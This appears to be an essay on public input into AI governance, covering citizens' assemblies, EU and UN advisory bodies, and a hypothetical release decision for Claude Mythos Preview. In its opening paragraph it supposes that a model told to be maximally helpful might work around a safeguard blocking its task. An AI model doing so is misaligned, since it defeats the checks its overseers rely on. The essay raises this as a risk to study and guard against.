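Only Collective Constitutional AI compared two models that differed solely in who had written their principles. The model with publicly written principles was no less competent, which is encouraging because a common objection to public input is that it would make models less competent. But this was one experiment on a 2023 model, using school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Today's models work for hours on their own, and a principle harmless in conversation could cause trouble during such work. For example, "Be as helpful as possible" might lead a model to work around a safeguard that blocks its task.

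The content of the principles can also affect how reliable a model is. Participants mostly agreed on principles such as honesty, clarity and fairness, which make a model more reliable if they affect it at all. If they had voted for a chatbot that always gives a definite answer, the model might have become less reliable. A sensible safeguard is to test the trained model before release and show the results to the people who wrote the principles, so that they can revise any that had bad effects. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI did this in these studies.

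All of these projects concerned how a chatbot should talk to its users, rather than decisions about catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a separate framework covers dangerous capabilities, and that neither users nor developers can override the Model Spec's rules against contributing to catastrophes. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, but staff from across the company approve the final version. In its 2025 study, OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt the public's suggestions for higher-level rules than for ordinary defaults.

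Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes the project that came closest to the subject of risk, a June 2023 survey in which a representative group of 1,000 Americans compared statements about what would make AI safe for the public. The organisers had written 92 of the 136 statements, but participants wrote all of the top five. The most popular statement was about people relying on AI without understanding it, and the second was a call for sufficient regulation. The least popular was a call to scrap regulations and let AI "run wild". OpenAI had agreed to consider the findings and respond to them, and six participants discussed their concerns with the company.

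The organisers had hoped to learn which dangers to design tests for, but participants cared more about who oversees AI than about any particular danger. One person wrote that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all. The organisers removed this statement before anyone could vote on it because they could not act on it.

Huang and colleagues warn that their method does not cover public input into how AI companies govern themselves, and that it could do harm by distracting people from that question. No project described here let the public choose a risk threshold, stop a release or decide how much evidence of safety a developer must provide. The results therefore can't show whether public control over those decisions would make catastrophic AI accidents more or less likely.

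## How citizens' assemblies use expert advice

Members of a citizens' assembly get time to study a question before they answer it. Most start with little technical knowledge, and much of what they learn comes from people the organisers chose. A critic can therefore ask whether an assembly gives power to the public or to the people who brief it.

### From the lottery to the vote

Organisers invite people at random, then pick a balanced group from those who accept. For the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, they generated 300,000 phone numbers, contacted 11,400 people and selected 190 candidates to fill quotas for age, gender, education, occupation, region and type of settlement. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers did not balance the group by attitudes to climate change, and that its members were more concerned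 about the environment than the French population. An assembly on AI could have a similar problem if people who fear or love AI are more willing to take part.

An assembly's size also affects whether it includes people from small minorities. If 5% of a population depends on a particular service, a purely random group of 11 people has a 57% chance of including none of them (0.95¹¹). The chance is 13% for a group of 40 and less than 0.1% for a group of 150.

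After selection, most assemblies go through the same steps, and organisers or experts can steer the result at each one.

| Step | What members do | How someone could steer the result |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Receive a question and limits on what they may propose | Leave an option off the agenda |
| Learning | Read briefings and hear introductory talks | Present a disputed claim as settled |
| Questioning | Put questions to witnesses | Invite witnesses who share one view |
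| Deliberation | Discuss the evidence in small groups, usually with a facilitator | Give advice on what to do when members asked only for facts |
| Drafting | Turn ideas into proposals | Change the meaning while writing the legal or technical text |
| Voting | Accept or reject the proposals | Bundle proposals so that members can't reject one alone |

Experts can do most of these things without meaning to. The question "Which tests should a model pass before release?" assumes that some models should be released, even though it sounds neutral. A briefing could accurately report either that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts or that it failed in seven, and members might form different impressions depending on which they read.

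### The French convention

President Emmanuel Macron set up the convention after the Yellow Vest protests, which began in 2018 partly because of a planned rise in the carbon tax. The government asked 150 people how to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". They met for seven main sessions between October 2019 and June 2020 and agreed on 149 proposals. The convention cost €6.7 million.

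Macron promised to pass the proposals on "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or to the government for direct action. In return, he wanted them ready to use. Few members could have written a bill, so the organisers gave them a group of 19 technical advisers and a separate group of six legal experts. Giraudet's team of 30 researchers, who observed the convention, knew of no earlier assembly with its own legal group.

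A governance committee ran the convention and randomly assigned members to five topics: housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production. Members heard from experts and sketched proposals. Between sessions, facilitators compiled the proposals, technical advisers assessed them, and legal advisers rewrote them in legal terms. At the next session, members corrected the new versions, and the cycle began again.

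All five topics concerned how people use energy, so members hardly discussed how France should produce it, including the role of nuclear power. The committee also chose most of the speakers. It did not always explain its choices or separate academic experts from campaigners. When several experts spoke on one subject, they took turns and could not challenge each other's evidence.

Ter-Minassian notes that members sometimes felt that experts were steering them, particularly when the advice conflicted with their own priorities. The observers saw some experts go beyond their role by pushing for certain measures or dismissing others. Facilitators did not always step in to protect the members' views.

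In the housing group, for example, advisers turned the members' ideas into a 34-page text. Members had read only six pages when they complained that words like "fines" and "penalty" kept appearing. They had accepted some compulsion but were uncomfortable imposing it on individuals and wanted to try incentives first. The advisers corrected the text. Members could also reject the lawyers' wording of their proposals, and they rejected five of 95 legal texts.

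Encouragingly, the members noticed, but "penalty" is an ordinary word. Suppose an AI assembly proposed that a model "must never complete" a simulated attack, and an adviser changed this to "must not reliably complete" it. Few lay people would realise that the new wording might allow a model that succeeds three times in ten.

Members defied the experts most clearly on the carbon tax. In the first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey supported raising the tax. In the second, a few members angrily interrupted economists discussing its advantages and disadvantages, saying that members weren't there to make up for the government's failings. The convention never returned to the subject. By the final session, 57% of those voting supported a five-year moratorium on discussing an increase, and 28% opposed it.

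This shows independence but is a poor example of deliberation. A few people cut short a discussion of a policy that many members had supported, so everyone else lost the chance to hear the rest of the evidence.

Members also lacked some expert advice they badly needed. Their task was to cut emissions by 40%, but nobody calculated whether their proposals would achieve that. The technical advisers rated the likely effect of each block of proposals on a rough scale from low to high, and members saw the ratings only days before the final vote. An assembly on AI could make the same mistake by approving dozens of sensible safeguards without learning whether the remaining risk exceeds its own limit.

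At the end, members voted on 44 blocks of up to 13 proposals each. If everybody likes four proposals in a block and 60% dislike the fifth, all five might still pass unanimously. Members approved 43 blocks, nearly all with at least 85% support. They rejected a cut in the working week from 35 to 28 hours, and only 60% supported a lower speed limit on motorways. Each member had helped to draw up only about a fifth of the proposals, so the high approval also reflects trust in the other groups.

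Giraudet and colleagues concluded that the members were still responsible for the proposals. In their view, expert opinion strongly shaped some measures, such as those on buildings, but the speed limit and the rules for the food industry differed noticeably from what most experts had suggested. One of the researchers, Hélène Landemore, was not neutral about assemblies, since she wants the public to have more power. But the group reported the convention's faults in detail, and the defeat of the carbon tax would be hard to explain if experts had been in control.

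### What the government did with the proposals

Macron accepted 146 of the 149 proposals. He rejected a lower speed limit, a 4% tax on company dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution.

The government then rewrote many of the proposals it had accepted. Members had wanted to make "ecocide", or grave damage to the environment, a crime, but the government made it a lesser offence, the French news site Natura Sciences reported. Parliament passed the resulting law in July 2021. The government had estimated that its draft would achieve half to two-thirds of the emissions target, and France's High Council on Climate suggested that the true effect would be smaller.

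Members met again in February 2021 to judge the government's response, and gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. About 20 of the 96 members who gave a score seem to have chosen zero as a protest, but without them the average would still be about 4.2. Members were much more positive about how far citizens' assemblies could improve democracy, giving an average score of 7.6.

Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) found in *Policy impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* that some of the members' recommendations had not been part of the established political debate before the convention. They also found that more detailed recommendations received a greater response. This creates a difficulty for any assembly, because members depend most on experts when they add detail.

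Learning can also make members less like the people they are supposed to represent. The French members could have asked for a referendum on their technical proposals, but a majority voted against it. Some argued that the public would not be as "enlightened" as they had become. Others feared that people would use the referendum to vote for or against Macron, and some members did not want to campaign. They may have missed an opportunity, since surveys found that more than 65% of the public supported each of the measures proposed for a referendum.

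### Do members learn, or just agree with the witnesses?

When the observers surveyed 65 French members in the final session, 92% named outside experts among the most important sources of their opinions. This could mean the members learned a lot or were easily led.

Deliberative polls provide better evidence, because researchers survey a random sample of people before and after they read briefings, talk in small groups and question experts. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) reports on a British poll in which about 300 people spent a weekend discussing crime. Participants answered more factual questions correctly afterwards. The share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%.

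Surveys taken only before and after a deliberative poll can't show which part of the event changed people's minds. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment within a weekend poll near New Haven, Connecticut. One randomly chosen half of the participants discussed the local airport first, while the other half first discussed whether towns should share tax revenue. The researchers surveyed everyone before the groups swapped subjects. Discussion changed opinions about tax revenue but had little effect on opinions about the airport, a familiar local dispute. Most people have thought less about AI evaluations than about their local airport, so an assembly on AI safety could change its members' opinions substantially.

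Witnesses may influence citizens more than the discussion that follows. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, followed a jury of 12 citizens considering the future of a road through an Australian rainforest. The jurors' opinions changed mostly while they were receiving information, before their formal deliberations. One small jury can't establish a general rule, but the finding is a good reason to plan witnesses and briefings as carefully as discussion.

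Judging whether a study is sound is harder than learning facts. In *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?*, McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) gave 248 people eligible for jury service a summary of a court case in which an expert presented a study. Some people read about a sound study. For others, the study had no comparison group, a second factor that could explain the result, or an experimenter whose expectations could have influenced it. People rated the study with no comparison group lower than the sound study, but they did not rate the other two flawed studies lower.

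Assembly members may do better than these mock jurors, who read a summary alone, because members can question a researcher and talk to one another. They would still need to know what to ask, such as what the Firefox test of Mythos Preview left out.

### Assemblies and forums on AI

The People's Panel on AI brought together 11 randomly selected members of the British public in 2023, alongside the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *The Participatory Turn* (Davies and Tennison, 2025) reports that the members learned about AI governance and proposed actions for industry, universities and government. Their requests included a global AI body with citizens on it and training to help workers adapt. Davies and Tennison, whose organisation ran the panel, say it showed that public input can keep up with AI governance. But the panel was small and had no power over the summit, and its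 requests were too general to show whether the members could judge technical evidence.

In 2023 Meta and Stanford University ran a Community Forum on chatbots, a deliberative poll of about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefings, talked in small online groups and asked experts questions. Most found it acceptable for chatbots to be humanlike and to use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew.

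In this format, experts don't help participants write proposals, so nobody can change a proposal's meaning while drafting it. But participants also have much less opportunity to change the question. They can say whether they accept a humanlike chatbot under certain conditions, but they can't add their own proposals to the final survey. Meta still makes the final decision. Davies and Tennison report that researchers who met in Paris in 2025 were still asking whether Meta's governance team could turn such exercises into meaningful change.

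In Switzerland, an assembly of 40 people produced 20 proposals on AI in November 2025, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Six months later, Snohomish County in Washington State held an assembly on the narrower question of how the county should use AI in its own services.

Organisers in Snohomish County sent letters to 15,000 random addresses and drew a representative sample, which began work on 2 May 2026, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. Each participant received $500. The league and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* put the number of participants at 40, but KNKX, a local radio station, gives 29 in *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* also gives 29, and estimates that the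 participants worked together for about 40 hours.

Over three weekends, members heard from law and technology professors, leaders of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway. They also heard from a journalist whose reporting on local officials' use of ChatGPT had helped prompt the assembly. Members learned that the county already used AI in number-plate cameras and in a tool that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. They acted out scenes, including one in which a caller reporting a heart attack could not make an AI operator understand how serious it was.

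No county staff spoke to the assembly. The county executive said it had kept them away to protect the assembly's independence, but several members wanted to question the people they were writing policy for. Staff who had chosen the tools might have defended them, but they also knew how the tools worked in practice. The organisers could have invited staff as witnesses without letting them help draft the recommendations.

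Assembly members voted anonymously on their phones, and a recommendation needed 80% support to pass. They approved 35 of more than 50 recommendations. They wanted staff to disclose when an email had been answered using AI, and they wanted humans to make all final decisions. They also asked for a permanent oversight board of independent technical experts, residents and county employees to continue the technical work. One member expected the board to classify systems by risk and plan how to audit them.

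The county council recognised the assembly's work in July, as Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*. Council members had said they would consider making the recommendations law but had not promised to adopt them.

### Public services and the most capable models

The Snohomish assembly is good evidence that lay people can make sensible rules for AI in public services, but much weaker evidence that they could judge the safety of the most capable models.

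Residents know what it is like to call an emergency line or wait for a reply from an official. The county can count how often a tool makes a mistake, and the council can stop using it. None of this would apply to a model that might help criminals attack hospitals, and the most important evidence about it might be secret.

But some of the value judgements are similar. One group in Snohomish proposed that the county stop using an AI system if an audit found an error rate above 15%. Others preferred a limit of 5%. For a system that handles 10,000 cases a year, a 15% limit allows 1,500 errors and a 5% limit allows 500.

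Neither number means much until someone defines an error. A clumsy sentence in a leaflet and a missed heart attack should not have the same limit. Experts could have listed each system's errors and estimated how often they happen, and members could then have set a separate limit for each kind. An assembly could discuss a risk threshold for a powerful model in the same way, but it would have to rely much more on the experts' estimates, because there may be no past accidents to count.

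None of these AI assemblies or forums chose such a threshold or decided whether a developer could release a model. The French convention is a closer test of how lay people handle a technical subject with very high stakes, even though it was about climate.

### Safeguards for expert testimony

Organisers can invite witnesses who disagree, so that each exposes the weaknesses in the other's evidence, but this doesn't always work. In *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence* (2008), Levett and Kovera gave mock jurors a trial transcript in which an expert relied on either sound or flawed research. Some transcripts also included an opposing expert. The jurors who read the opposing testimony became more sceptical of all the expert evidence, but they got no better at telling sound from flawed research.

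If a citizens' assembly hears one expert witness from each side, an AI developer could find someone to contradict an evaluator whose work is sound, and a fringe view can look as common as a mainstream one. It would be better for the witnesses to write a joint statement before they appear, setting out where they agree, where they differ and what evidence would change their minds. English civil courts can ask expert witnesses for something similar. The organisers should also tell members how widely other specialists hold each view.

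Letting members choose some of the witnesses protects them from a biased list, and works best once they have heard enough to know what is missing. In the first week, members of an AI assembly might ask for the field's most famous people, many of whom run companies or campaigns, but by the third week they might ask for an engineer who can explain why two tests of the same model gave different results. The organisers should reserve time and money for these later requests, since the French members did not always get the witnesses they asked for.

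An independent evidence committee could check briefings and choose the other witnesses by published criteria. The French governance committee was not independent enough to serve as a model. One of its co-chairs intervened in the discussions as an expert, and some of its members gave their own opinions on proposals. Several also belonged to the public council that hosted the convention, and the council's future was in doubt at the time. The final report recommended a larger role for the council, although this had no direct link to emissions. That doesn't prove anyone planted the recommendation, but people with a stake in the outcome should not control the evidence.

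An evidence committee for AI safety would need people who understand evaluations, can see confidential results and don't depend on a developer for money. Few people may meet all three conditions, so the committee should publish its members' interests and let outsiders challenge its briefings. It should not help draft proposals, because assembly members may find it hard to reject advice from the people who choose their evidence.

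Recording dissent makes it easier to see disagreement that a vote concealed. In Snohomish, Jessica Rhodes and a few other members felt the facilitators had dismissed their concerns about the environmental effects of data centres. They wrote their own recommendations, which the facilitators added to the final report as an appendix after some argument. The report also listed proposals with between 50% and 80% support.

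One proposal, that the county use AI to help employees and not to replace whole departments, got 79% support. If all 29 people voted, 23 were in favour and the other six were enough to block it. A council that saw only the approved proposals might have thought the assembly had no clear opinion about replacing staff. The French convention would have given parliament better information if members had voted on each of the 149 proposals separately.

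Experts should be able to record their objections too, as long as they separate facts from preferences. If an assembly recommends a test that can't detect the danger it is meant to find, an evaluator should explain this in the report. If the evaluator thinks the assembly has been too cautious, they should label this as an opinion about how much risk to accept.

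## Arrangements that pair expert bodies with public ones

Citizens' assemblies usually only make recommendations, but in 2018 Michigan voters amended the state constitution to give a commission of ordinary citizens the final say over a technical task, drawing the state's electoral districts. Members are chosen through three rounds of random draws, and political insiders can't serve. Bagenstos (2026), in *Lottocracy as a Protector of Democracy?*, calls the commission's first set of maps an overall success because they treated the political parties very fairly. However, a federal court struck down several districts around Detroit as unconstitutional racial gerrymanders.

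The commission's voting rights experts had wrongly told it to keep the Black share of a district's voting-age population between 35% and 45%. Detroit residents objected loudly, but the commissioners deferred to the experts almost entirely, despite their own doubts. They had hired only one outside voting rights lawyer, and they treated enforcing that lawyer's advice as their general counsel's job. Bagenstos, a law professor who helped draft the amendment, notes that the amendment carefully restrained partisan insiders but not experts.

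The commissioners had the power to say no, but only one source of evidence on the question that mattered most. An arrangement for AI could fail in the same way, so it helps to ask who frames the options, who supplies the evidence, who can say no, and what happens when experts and the public disagree.

### The European Union's panel and forum

The EU's AI Act created two advisory bodies, one of which is a scientific panel on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. The panel has up to 60 members on renewable two-year terms, with at most three from any one country, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for these models. It can also request information and formally alert the office to a possible systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale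 harm across the EU.

Panel members can't work for a developer of these models or have a contract with one during their term, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. This makes them more independent than evaluators whom a developer chooses and pays.

The advisory forum is broader, but unlike a citizens' assembly, it has no seats for randomly chosen citizens. According to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*, the Commission chose the forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants in civil society, academia and industry. Five official bodies, including the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, have permanent seats. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, ECNL, a group that supports non-profit organisations,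 counts only 36 members from registered non-profits, or about 21%.

The forum also started late. Applications closed in September 2025, and by April 2026 more than 35 civil society organisations and researchers were asking the AI Office what had happened to it. The Commission appointed both bodies on 1 June 2026, and the forum's first meeting was due on 19 June, according to the fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2026). By then it had missed the chance to advise on guidelines for banned and high-risk uses of AI, and on a package of amendments to the Act. It still had to agree on its rules of procedure and co-chairs.

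On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of AI models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Neither the panel nor the forum can stop a release, but the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. If the two bodies disagree about how serious a danger is, the Commission decides which to follow.

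### A code written by expert chairs

Experts had more influence over the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts chaired or co-chaired the working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaigners, commented on successive drafts and could object to anything in them, but the chairs decided which objections led to changes. The Commission published the final version in July 2025.

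Developers can decline to sign the code, although they still have to obey the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires each developer to define how much systemic risk it will accept and to justify that level. The code took more than nine months to draft, but it leaves this decision, the one that most needed public input, to the companies.

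In the opinion article *Regulating AI without the people*, Alrawi (2025) makes a similar complaint about the AI Act itself, arguing that industry groups shaped it far more than people harmed by AI systems did. One of those people was Franciska Manuputty, a single mother. The Dutch tax authorities used an algorithmic system to falsely accuse her of benefits fraud, then ordered her to repay €30,000. Alrawi wants EU countries to hold local public forums before they adopt national AI plans, and an independent observatory to study AI's effects through fieldwork.

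Both ideas would help officials learn about existing harms, but they would do less to settle how much risk of a catastrophe to accept.

### The United Nations and the citizens' track

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly also created a pair of bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise research in an annual report without prescribing policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a series of meetings where governments and other groups can discuss the report. The UN convened all 193 member states for the first session, which opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

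The Dialogue is public only in that governments represent their people, and some do this much better than others. It can't order a company to withhold a model. Governments could all do nothing even if the panel warned of a danger and most of the world's population wanted action.

The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants to add community assemblies and a global citizens' deliberation to this process. It released a white paper around the time of the Geneva meeting, and on 31 July it published recommendations for the next Dialogue. The citizens' track is still mostly a plan, and in September the campaign was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

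Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) had earlier set out several options for such a track. In one, regional citizen panels would give their views, either in response to scientific reports or ahead of a summit, and delegates would present them. Experts and citizens would then discuss the same evidence, and anyone could see where they disagreed. Governments could still ignore the citizens, but they would find it harder to say that nobody had objected.

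### What three governments did with public comments

Most governments already hear from the public in a simpler way, by publishing a document and inviting comments. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three such consultations on AI.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models that anyone can download | Plan for adopting AI ethically | Responsible AI |
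| Comment period | 5 weeks in 2024 | 9 days in 2024 | 9 weeks in 2023 |
| Submissions | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) | Individuals (36% of published submissions) |
| Published afterwards | A report that did not show how comments had influenced it | A final plan, six days later | A report linking comments to planned measures |

The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. In Colombia, the ministry did not attach the draft plan to its call for comments, and one respondent had trouble finding it. The ministry said comments had improved the plan, but the final version kept the draft's structure and did not mark any changes.

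Aaronson and Moreno conclude that all three governments informed and consulted people and acknowledged their comments, but that none was truly responsive. This seems a little harsh on Australia. Its government held 11 roundtables and a virtual town hall with 345 participants. Its main response to the public was to consult more experts, through a temporary group on AI safeguards, but many of those who commented had called for specialist oversight.

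In the United States and Colombia, nobody outside government could tell whether a good comment had changed anything. This is a bigger problem than the low numbers, since one comment that finds a serious flaw can be worth more than a thousand that don't. Officials could fix this with little effort by publishing each major objection with a reply.

The same four questions bring out how much these arrangements have in common:

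| Arrangement | Who frames the options? | Who supplies the evidence? | Who can say no? | What if experts and the public disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU panel and forum | Mostly the Commission | Panel and forum members | The Commission | The Commission chooses |
| EU code of practice | The AI Act and the expert chairs | The chairs and participants, including developers | Developers can refuse to sign | The chairs settle the text, and developers define acceptable risk |
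| UN panel and Dialogue | Governments | The panel | Each government, under its own laws | Each government chooses |
| Public comments | The government | Anyone who responds | The government | The government chooses |

In all of these arrangements, people outside government and industry can give advice but can't block anything. Some newer arrangements in the United States include no public body. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now, and the Public Isn’t in the Room* (Austin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate safety tests and incident reports. They modelled it on the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. A federal agency oversees that body, but nobody has a similar role over the new authority, which the companies will fund themselves.

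### A global assembly as a witness

Developers and governments may want to slow down but fear that their rivals won't. Landemore and Tang's September 2026 plan addresses this problem, which no national body can solve. They compare it to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position, but any of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after one.

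Suppose slowing down is worth 10 points to each of five developers if they all do it and nothing if any rival races, while racing is worth 4. If a developer thinks each of its four rivals has an independent 75% chance of slowing down, the chance that all four will is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. Slowing down is then worth only 3.2 points on average, so the developer races. If its confidence in each rival rises to 85%, the chance that all four will slow down is about 52%. Slowing down is then worth 5.2 points on average, which makes it the better choice.

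Landemore and Tang want to give everyone better grounds for confidence. They think this takes verification, which outside evaluators could provide, and a witness all sides believe. As the witness, they propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both AI developers and national governments. Lay members couldn't check a training run themselves, but a rival might trust them more than evaluators the developer had hired.

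The plan depends on whether the AI race is a stag hunt, in which a developer does best by slowing down if the others do too. If a developer would gain 12 points by racing while everyone else slowed down, it would do better to race even if it were certain that its rivals would keep their word. More assurance would then make racing more tempting. Such a race would need penalties as well as a witness. An assembly would also lose much of its value if a government could pressure members from its own country, because other governments would stop believing the assembly.

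In a separate plan from August, Landemore proposed a worldwide consultation about what AI should be for. Chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of people for their views and help turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI. People would then discuss it online, and local and national assemblies would contribute to a global one, which could amend or replace the draft. Landemore suggests that the UN convene the consultation and compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face consequences for ignoring.

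This could gather views on a larger scale than any assembly can. However, AI companies would control the models used to ask the questions and summarise the answers. Landemore suggests using several models, so that differences between their outputs leave a record people can check, but acknowledges that a few companies would still control them.

### A council that chooses constitutions

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a smaller body with more direct power. A representative group of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose three model constitutions, and developers seeking federal contracts that require a model constitution would have to train their models on one of the three.

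The council would select constitutions rather than write them. AI companies and research organisations could submit candidates, and so could members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, would analyse the submissions and test models trained on the chosen constitutions. If a new ability made a constitution inadequate, CAISI could call the council back and suggest amendments.

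Lay people are better suited to choosing between finished documents than to drafting them, and the council could compare how models trained on each document behave. The contracts give developers a reason to comply. Frazier contrasts this arrangement with the public votes that Facebook once held on some of its policies, which failed because few users took part.

But CAISI would have too much influence over the evidence. It would assess the candidates, test the resulting models, suggest amendments and probably help write the briefing. In Michigan, lay members who relied on one source of advice could not tell when it was wrong. The council would need a second group of evaluators and the right to publish both groups' findings, especially since officials have reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

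Giving developers three options also weakens the council's control. If two constitutions forbid a model from helping with a risky kind of hacking and the third allows it, a developer can adopt the third. A constitution also can't settle whether a model is too dangerous to release, because someone who steals a copy could retrain it to ignore the constitution.

### Contesting decisions instead of making them

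Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, are wary of relying on company-run forums. A company can leave awkward questions off the agenda, and a consensus can hide that some people never had a chance to object. They argue that the public also needs ways to challenge decisions after they are made, for example through courts or an ombudsman. The possibility of a challenge gives decision-makers a reason to consider people's interests beforehand.

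They set out three conditions for this. People must be able to organise, because few individuals have the time or money to take on an AI company. Power must be divided, so that whoever makes a decision isn't the only one who judges complaints about it. And people need independent information, such as audits, to know when something is wrong.

Cohen and Suzor see contestation as an addition to other forms of participation, but it could also be the public's main power. Experts and officials would then make most decisions quickly, without recruiting an assembly for every model, and the public would challenge a decision only when it had a reason to. The framing would also be more open, because objectors would choose what to object to.

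The information condition is hardest to meet for powerful models. The American government, for example, refused to release its testing framework. Legal challenges also favour people who can afford lawyers, including AI companies that want to overturn a safety decision. Above all, many challenges come after the harm, which is too late if people have already copied a dangerous model.

### Claude Mythos Preview under a combined arrangement

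These ideas could work together. For example, a country could have asked a citizens' assembly to set limits for officials before Anthropic had to decide about Claude Mythos Preview, and to review the officials' conduct afterwards. These are two of the tasks that *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests. The limits, estimates and deadlines in this example are invented.

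A year before the decision, a citizens' assembly decides that no release may add more than one percentage point to the yearly probability that a cyberattack closes a region's emergency departments for a day or longer. Because nobody can measure the added risk exactly, the assembly also decides that officials must refuse a release if there is more than a 10% chance that it would exceed this limit. Under the cut-off rule, a 10% threshold means that a wrongful release is considered nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The legislature then writes the limit into law.

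When Anthropic finishes the model, three teams of evaluators get four weeks to study it. An independent agency chooses and pays them. They don't report the model's three successes in ten simulated network attacks simply as a 30% success rate, because with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. They also ask hospital staff how long it takes to install security updates. Then each team estimates the chance that a release would exceed the limit:

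| | Team A | Team B | Team C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 5% | 20% | 45% | 23% |
| Release to selected partners | 2% | 4% | 12% | 6% |

The teams also explain why they disagree. Team C, for example, might expect hospitals to take months to install the updates, while Team A expects most to do it within weeks.

Officials have one week to apply the limit. They refuse a general release and allow a release to partners, based on the averages. They would have to publish their reasons and win a vote in the legislature to permit a general release anyway. Anthropic chose the same result, but now the company can't reverse it when a competitor releases a similar model, and the public knows who is responsible.

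Six months later, the assembly reviews the decision. Its members can see the confidential evidence and question evaluators who did not work on the case. They ask whether officials followed the limit and whether hospitals outside the partner programme received the fixes in time. They can also recommend a different limit for future models. They shouldn't put much weight on no hospital having closed, because even a release that added five percentage points to the yearly risk, five times the limit, would probably not cause an attack that closed a hospital in its first year.

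### How it could fail

Delay is less of a danger here than in most public processes, because the assembly meets only before and after the decision. The evaluators and officials need five weeks in total, one week less than Anthropic took. But the EU took nine months to appoint its advisory forum after applications closed, and a similar delay in starting the assembly might leave officials with no limit to apply.

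The law also has to say what happens if officials miss their deadline. They can approve a dangerous model by doing nothing if the release then goes ahead, or block a safe one if the model stays withheld. One solution is to keep the model withheld for a few more weeks and then pass the decision to a judge, as long as the clock doesn't start until the developer has handed over all the evidence.

A limit can be vague even if its numbers are precise. The assembly said officials must refuse a release if there is more than a 10% chance of exceeding the limit, but it didn't say whose estimate counts. If officials use the average, partners can have the model. If any one team can block a release, nobody can have it because Team C estimated 12%, not even defenders who need it to find flaws. The limit also has to define a release, or a developer could keep adding partners without asking again until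 its programme was close to a general release.

Capturing one team could be enough to change the result. If Anthropic persuaded Team C to lower its estimate for a general release from 45% to 3%, the average would fall to about 9% and officials would allow the release. Letting any team block a release would prevent this, since Team B's estimate would still be 20%. But a competitor could then stop the release by persuading a single team to raise its estimate. Whichever rule the assembly chooses, the teams should work separately at first and publish their reasoning, so that other specialists can question an estimate that suddenly changes.

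The assembly could also fall under the influence of its own advisers, as Michigan's commission did. It should hear from at least two independent sources on any technical point that could decide the limit. The safeguards for expert witnesses at citizens' assemblies would also help. Its staff should help members question the advice but let them decide whether to follow it.

Finally, the arrangement would achieve little if officials could treat the limit as advice. Someone outside government needs the power to enforce it, and Cohen and Suzor's approach is most useful here. A hospital or patients' group could ask a court to stop officials from approving a release that breaks the limit. This right is only useful before the release, so officials would have to announce their decision a few days before it took effect. Even then, the court could not stop a developer in another country from publishing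 a similar model for anyone to download.
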